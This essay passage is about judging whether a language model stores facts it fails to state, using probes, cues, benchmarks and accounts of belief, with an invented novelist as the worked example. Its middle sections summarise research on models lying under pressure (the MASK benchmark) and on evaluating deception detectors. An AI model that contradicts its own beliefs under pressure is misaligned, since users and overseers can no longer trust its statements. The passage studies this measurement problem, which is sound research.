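The forecasts were also well calibrated. Predicted probabilities differed from actual success rates by about one percentage point on average on familiar tasks, and by about four on new benchmarks. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary for a wider audience, gives an accuracy of about 88% on new tasks for models such as GPT-4o. In the preprint, however, 0.88 is GPT-4o's AUROC on familiar tasks, which is not the share of predictions that are right. Its AUROC on new tasks is 0.85.

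The method predicted some models much better than others. On new benchmarks, the AUROC was 0.83 for GPT-4o but only 0.71 for o1, the most accurate model in the study. Zhou and colleagues think this is partly because they had too few questions hard enough for the best models. Models have improved much since then, so the scales now need harder questions. The researchers also expect more varied training questions to improve forecasts for new benchmarks.

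The ratings can help identify auxiliary factors because we can assign them without looking at the model's mistakes. Suppose an exercise contains ten easy additions, and the model must get all ten right to pass. If it gets each one right 95% of the time, independently, it will pass only about 60% of the time. The exercise gets a high rating for the amount of work but a low one for quantitative reasoning, so if the model fails, we would not have to conclude that it is bad at addition. But correctly predicting a failure does not prove that the highest demand caused it. To show that, we would have to lower this demand, keep the others the same, and see whether the model improved.

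The scales are much less useful for a single fact. They measure how specialised the required knowledge is, and a model can know one obscure fact but lack another equally obscure one. Rising demands separated success from failure least clearly on the scale for knowledge of social science. The questions about the Boardwalk and about where Oasis first played would probably get almost the same ratings, although the model in our example answers only one of them.

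That makes the ratings a good baseline for testing a claim of retrieval failure. Suppose we choose 100 facts about first gigs and ask about each in both directions. The ratings predict a 60% chance of a right answer on every question. Someone who blames the order of the question predicts 85% when we name the band and 35% when we name the club. The model then gets 82 and 38 right. We can compare the forecasts by their Brier scores, which average the squared difference between the predicted probability and the result (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). Lower is better, and a forecast of 50% every time would score 0.25. The ratings score 0.24 and the forecast based on order scores 0.19.

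Difficulty alone therefore does not explain these failures. But a sceptic who thinks the model has stored each fact in only one direction would have made the same prediction as the defender, so the result does not help us choose between them.

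## When the criteria disagree and when to drop the claim

Suppose we run four tests on a single wrong answer. In all 15 samples, a model says that Elsa Lindqvist, our invented novelist from Turku, was born in Gothenburg. A probe that scores each city ranks Turku above Gothenburg. When we start the answer with "T", the model completes it as "Turku". But when we ask in a new conversation which river flows through her birthplace, it names the Göta älv, which is Gothenburg's river.

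The repeated answer and the river favour a stored falsehood, while the probe and the cue favour a retrieval failure. To weigh these results, we need to know how likely each one is under each explanation. The figures below are made up, but known-answer tests could supply real ones.

| Result | Guess | Stored falsehood | Retrieval failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Gothenburg" in all 15 samples | 40% | 90% | 50% |
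| The probe prefers Turku | 30% | 20% | 80% |
| "T" brings out "Turku" | 30% | 20% | 80% |
| The model names the Göta älv | 30% | 80% | 20% |

If the results are independent under each explanation, we can multiply down the columns, which gives 0.0108 for a guess, 0.0288 for a stored falsehood and 0.064 for a retrieval failure. Someone who started out thinking the three were equally likely should now give them probabilities of 10%, 28% and 62%.

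But the probe and the cue are probably not independent. Both tests supply at least part of the name "Turku", and both would respond to a vague association between Lindqvist and Finland. In the extreme case, the cue works whenever the probe prefers Turku and never otherwise, so we should count the two results as one. The probability of retrieval failure then drops to 31%, and the probability of a stored falsehood rises to 55%.

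The leading explanation therefore depends on a correlation that nobody has measured. We could measure it by running both tests on planted facts and on novelists the model never read about, and recording how often both tests succeed. This would give us the joint probability directly, so we wouldn't have to multiply the tests' separate probabilities.

The other two results may also share a cause, because a model that places every Swedish-sounding writer in Gothenburg will repeat the city and name its river. If a guessing model names the Göta älv only when it also repeats "Gothenburg", the chance of both is 30% instead of 12%, and the probability that the model guessed rises to 29%, slightly above that of retrieval failure.

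The three explanations also don't cover every case. A model can store both Turku and Gothenburg as Lindqvist's birthplace, and such a model could easily produce all four results. We can check by asking about each city separately. If the model answers yes to both and no to other cities, it has probably stored both. Its wrong answer would then be both a retrieval failure and a stored falsehood.

Results can also depend on each other when a model's answers follow the same written reasoning. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) had two models reason about a case several times, then asked for several probability estimates after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the estimates for a case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. With a correlation of 0.5, five answers that follow the same reasoning provide only about as much information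 as 1.7 independent ones, so the model should reason anew for each test.

### How confident the probe and the model are

A probe can favour Turku by a wide or tiny margin. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) took this margin into account when comparing linear probes with the answers of two older models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J. In one of its examples, a model gives a high probability to "yes" when asked whether the musician Sting is a police officer, but a probe favours "no".

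They sorted the results by whether the model was confidently right, unsure or confidently wrong, and did the same for the probe. They named three kinds of disagreement:

- In *confabulation*, the model is confidently wrong and the probe is unsure.
- In "*deception*", the model is confidently wrong and the probe is confidently right. The researchers use the word because earlier papers did, and do not claim that the model intends to mislead anyone.
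- In *heterogeneity*, the model and the probe do well on different questions, so that one is often confidently right where the other is unsure.

Most disagreements were confabulation or heterogeneity. Confident contradictions were rare on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions that people had typed into a search engine, and on SciQ, a set of science questions. The model was right and the probe wrong nearly as often as the reverse. Only CREAK, a set of true and false statements, produced a significant number of "deception" cases, and the probe also made many errors there.

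The table gives GPT-J's accuracy. The last column is for a weighted average of the model's and the probe's probabilities.

| Questions | Model's answers | Probe | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 61.8% | 62.5% | 62.7% |
| SciQ | 84.1% | 88.6% | 90.5% |
| CREAK | 50.4% | 71.0% | 71.3% |

On SciQ, the combination beat the probe by almost 2 points, so the model's answers contained information that the probe missed. A probe can therefore be more accurate overall than the model's answers and still be wrong about a fact that the model gets right.

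The CREAK result is weak evidence of hidden knowledge, because the model's answers were no better than chance. A model that called every statement true would be confidently wrong about all the false ones, and a fairly accurate probe would be right about most of those. This is the misplaced cut-off that Villuri and colleagues found. Liu and colleagues used only one prompt for each set of questions and think that better prompts could change the CREAK result substantially. The probe had also been trained on labelled examples, while the model had not. When Liu and colleagues trained GPT2-XL on correct answers, it beat the probe by 6.9 points on SciQ and 4.0 on CREAK, though the probe stayed 1.7 points ahead on BoolQ.

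In the Lindqvist example, we should look at the probe's actual scores. If it gives Turku 0.55 and Gothenburg 0.45, the disagreement counts as confabulation and is weak evidence of a retrieval failure. Scores of 0.95 and 0.05 would be much stronger evidence. But classifying the disagreement as confabulation doesn't show whether the model was guessing or had stored a falsehood, since the model can be confidently wrong in either case.

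### Crediting a belief only when the answers agree

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) use a stricter rule in *The MASK Benchmark*. To measure how often models lie, they first had to establish what a model believes. Each of their 1,500 examples contains a statement with something left open, such as "The US poverty rate in 2020 {was/was not} above 5%", and a prompt that pressures the model to say something false about it.

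The researchers record what the model says under pressure, then ask about the same statement three times without pressure. For yes-or-no statements, they add two indirect questions. A second language model reads each reply and works out which version of the statement it supports, if any. If the replies given without pressure agree, the researchers treat them as the model's belief and count contradicting it under pressure as a lie. If those replies conflict or show no knowledge, they record "no belief" and never count the example as a lie.

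To check the procedure, Ren and colleagues labelled 150 examples by hand, and their labels matched the automatic ones 86.4% of the time. They also asked GPT-4o afterwards, outside its assigned role, whether its earlier statement was true. Excluding evasive replies, its answers agreed with their labels 83.6% of the time. Larger models gave consistent replies more often.

Under this rule, our model would probably believe that Lindqvist was not born in Finland, because it names Gothenburg every time and its answer about the river fits. The rule ignores the probe and the cue, so it would count a retrieval failure that affects every neutral question as a false belief. It can also count a guess as a belief. If a model leans towards "was not" for no specific reason and says it 80% of the time, five independent replies will all agree about 33% of the time.

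The rule can also miss real beliefs. A model that has stored a fact and answers each question correctly 95% of the time will get all five right only 77% of the time, and in most of the remaining cases the benchmark will record "no belief". That result means that the replies failed a consistency check, and the model may still have stored the fact.

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, point out that a prompt that seems to make a model lie may instead have changed what it believes, or the model may be playing a part in a story. Ren and colleagues tried to prevent this by leaving out obvious role-play and prompts that claim to present new evidence. But Smith and colleagues use one of the benchmark's examples to show how hard it is to tell lying from role-play. In the group that example comes from, the prompt supplies the facts, and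 there are no separate belief questions, according to *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025). Agreement between separate replies therefore can't help distinguish the two here.

The same problem affects claims of suppression. If a user insists that Lindqvist came from Gothenburg and the model agrees, it may have accepted the claim or only given in. Later in the same conversation, we could tell the model to ignore what the user wants to hear, then ask which river flows through Lindqvist's home town. If it names the Aura, which flows through Turku, it had probably only given in.

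### Where to look for the competence

Neither rule defines what counts as the model knowing that Lindqvist was born in Turku. Hu and Levy suggest that a model's competence could lie in the probabilities it gives to sentences, and its performance in its replies to prompts. We would then compare the probability of "Elsa Lindqvist was born in Turku" with that of the same sentence about Gothenburg. If the Gothenburg sentence is more probable, then on this view the model doesn't know the fact, even if the cue brings out the right answer.

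That seems too strict for facts, because Gothenburg is the larger city and may appear more often in text. Hu and Levy were writing about grammar, where researchers can choose pairs of sentences that largely cancel such effects. A defender of their view could do something similar here by measuring how much Lindqvist's name changes each city's probability. Suppose that, compared with other Swedish-sounding names, it raises Gothenburg from 10% to 12% and Turku from 0.1% to 2%. Gothenburg is still the more probable answer, but Turku has become 20 times as probable, so the model seems to have stored something specific about her. Outsiders often can't measure this in commercial models. OpenAI, for example, stopped giving users arbitrary token probabilities for one of its models two days before a conference accepted Hu and Levy's paper.

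Millière and Rathkopf think the most direct way to find out whether an auxiliary factor caused a failure is to look inside the model. Researchers might trace the steps by which the model recalls birthplaces it gets right, and find that the same steps lead to Turku for Lindqvist before a separate process replaces Turku with a large Swedish city. The competence would then be intact. Millière and Rathkopf warn that, as with probes, a feature found inside a network may contribute very little to what the network does.

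It is also hard to say which process is the separate one. A preference for large cities may be part of how the model gets other birthplaces right, in which case it belongs to the competence. Millière and Rathkopf accept that we can't settle such matters in advance. They expect researchers to keep revising their descriptions of the competence and the mechanism, using each to refine the other. Blocking the suspected process could help here. If the model then gives the right answer for Lindqvist and does as well as before on other writers, the process was probably an auxiliary factor. If its other answers get worse, the process was probably part of the competence.

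Grzankowski and colleagues look for the best explanation of a failure, so they can credit a model with knowledge without having traced the mechanism. They compare some language model errors to human errors that nobody takes as proof of a missing ability. In one well-known experiment, people study a list of words such as "bed", "rest" and "tired", and later confidently remember "sleep", which was not on the list. A model might connect Lindqvist with Gothenburg in the same way if she had studied and published there.

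A writer has some connection with almost any city a model might name, so anyone can blame association for almost any wrong answer. The memory experiment avoids this problem because the researchers can predict which word people will falsely remember. Someone who blames association for the Lindqvist error should likewise predict that the model will misplace other writers who made their careers far from home, and do better with those who stayed.

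Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, tie a capability to what a model would reliably do if it tried. This account fits suppression well, because a model trained to withhold a fact is not trying to state it. It helps less with Lindqvist, because the model seems to have tried 15 times and failed every time. It therefore can't reliably answer that question, although it may be able to when given the first letter.

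A defender could say that the model was not trying, but we would then need a sign of trying other than a correct answer to the question itself. For example, if the model answers similar questions correctly under the same instructions, it was probably trying with Lindqvist as well.

### When there may be no definite answer

The model may neither believe nor fail to believe that Lindqvist was born in Turku. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) describes dispositionalism, the theory that believing something means having a suitable set of dispositions across many actual and possible situations. Our model has some of the dispositions that go with this belief and lacks others. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel calls such mixed states in-between belief, and thinks that whether someone in such a state believes the claim need not have a yes-or-no answer. Someone who can't recall a former neighbour's surname, but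 recognises it in a list, may be in such a state. Once we have said what she can and can't do, there may be nothing more to find out about whether she believes that this was his name. Smith and colleagues also allow that the beliefs of current language models may be underdetermined.

However, mixed answers can come from a perfectly definite state. Smolin and Wilder asked nine models 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three areas: testing patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a party game and predicting the results of social science experiments. Some questions asked for a probability, and others for a decision. They assumed that a single number *z*, between 0 and 1, expresses how strongly the model believes that, say, a certain player is the werewolf. For each yes-or-no decision,

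ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = α + β ln(*z*/(1 − *z*)),

where *p* is the probability of "yes", and α and β (which must be positive) are constants for that question. They inferred *z* from some of the answers and used it to predict the rest. For the strongest models, the predictions scored between 0.8 and 0.95 on a generalised form of AUC.

The constants let the threshold differ between questions. A model might say that an event is 60% likely but refuse a bet that wins two points if it happens and loses one if it does not. That bet gains points on average whenever the chance is above a third. One definite belief could produce both answers if the model is more cautious about bets. Weaker models often required more confidence when the researchers described a decision as a bet.

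Someone who accepts in-between belief could reply that the weaker models support their view, because a single number predicted those models' answers much less well. They could also point out that these were judgments about information in the prompt, and that recall of stored facts may be less coherent. Both points seem fair, but before concluding that there is no definite fact about Turku, we should check whether the model has stored both cities and whether our questions set different thresholds.

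Broersen (2025), in *The Knowledge-Behaviour Disconnect in LLM-based Chatbots*, leaves even less room for hidden knowledge. He treats what a chatbot asserts as its knowledge, and argues that this knowledge never guides its behaviour. Chatbots can recite the rules of chess perfectly and then make an illegal move. He imagines a model trained on texts that misstate the rules but contain legal games, and argues that it would learn both patterns without detecting any conflict. When a chatbot states a fact, he thinks its knowledge and behaviour can't differ, because the statement is both. On that view, a model that answers "Gothenburg" has no unexpressed knowledge of Turku.

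But the same model answers "Turku" when we give it a letter, and if we take both answers at face value, it knows two incompatible things. The imagined chess model shows that a model's statements and actions can differ, but not that they always do. There is also evidence against the word "never". Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues found that a model answered more questions correctly when they gave it a list of facts it had written earlier, so its statements can affect its later answers. Broersen could reply that the model is only continuing a longer text, not acting on knowledge. Even so, we could ask which prompts produce "Turku" and whether they also produce correct answers about facts the model never learned.

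### When to withdraw the claim

Suppose someone claims that the model knows facts about a set of novelists, including Lindqvist, but fails to retrieve them. They should withdraw the claim if the recovery they predicted does not happen, provided that the test could have detected it. If a cue recovers only 25% of planted facts that a model otherwise fails to recall, and 20% of facts it never learned, then its failure to recover facts about the novelists is very weak evidence against the claim.

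Researchers should also withdraw the claim if the cue works equally well on facts the model never learned, but they need to define how close the recovery rates must be to count as equal. If the cue recovers 60% of the missed facts and 57% of the never-learned facts, with 100 facts in each group, the true difference could easily be anywhere from −11 to 17 percentage points. That result makes a predicted difference of 20 points unlikely, but it is compatible with a predicted difference of 5.

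Another reason to withdraw the claim is that the excuse changes after every test. A defender might first blame the order of the question, then Lindqvist's Swedish name, and then the possibility that the training text called Turku by its Swedish name, Åbo. Each explanation is reasonable and testable. But suppose all three fail, and each failure is half as likely if the model has stored her birthplace as if it hasn't. If the failures are independent, someone who began 80% confident should drop to 67%, then 50%, then 33%. A defender who returns to 80% with each new excuse is ignoring the results.

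Finally, someone who thinks the model is guessing may make forecasts as accurate as ours. The tests then support neither view, and our only remaining evidence is the share of the model's errors, across all topics, that involve facts it has stored. Calderon and colleagues' results suggest that this share is high for GPT-5, so if that were our model, we could still reasonably bet that it has stored Lindqvist's birthplace. But we should drop the claim that its answers to our questions about her are evidence of this.

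Even if we withdraw the claim, the model may still know something about Lindqvist. It may have stored only that she came from Finland, which would explain why the probe and the cue both favoured Turku. That narrower claim needs its own test. We could ask the model for Lindqvist's country of birth, ask the same about Karin Dahlberg, who never appears in the training text, and see whether it says "Finland" more often for Lindqvist.
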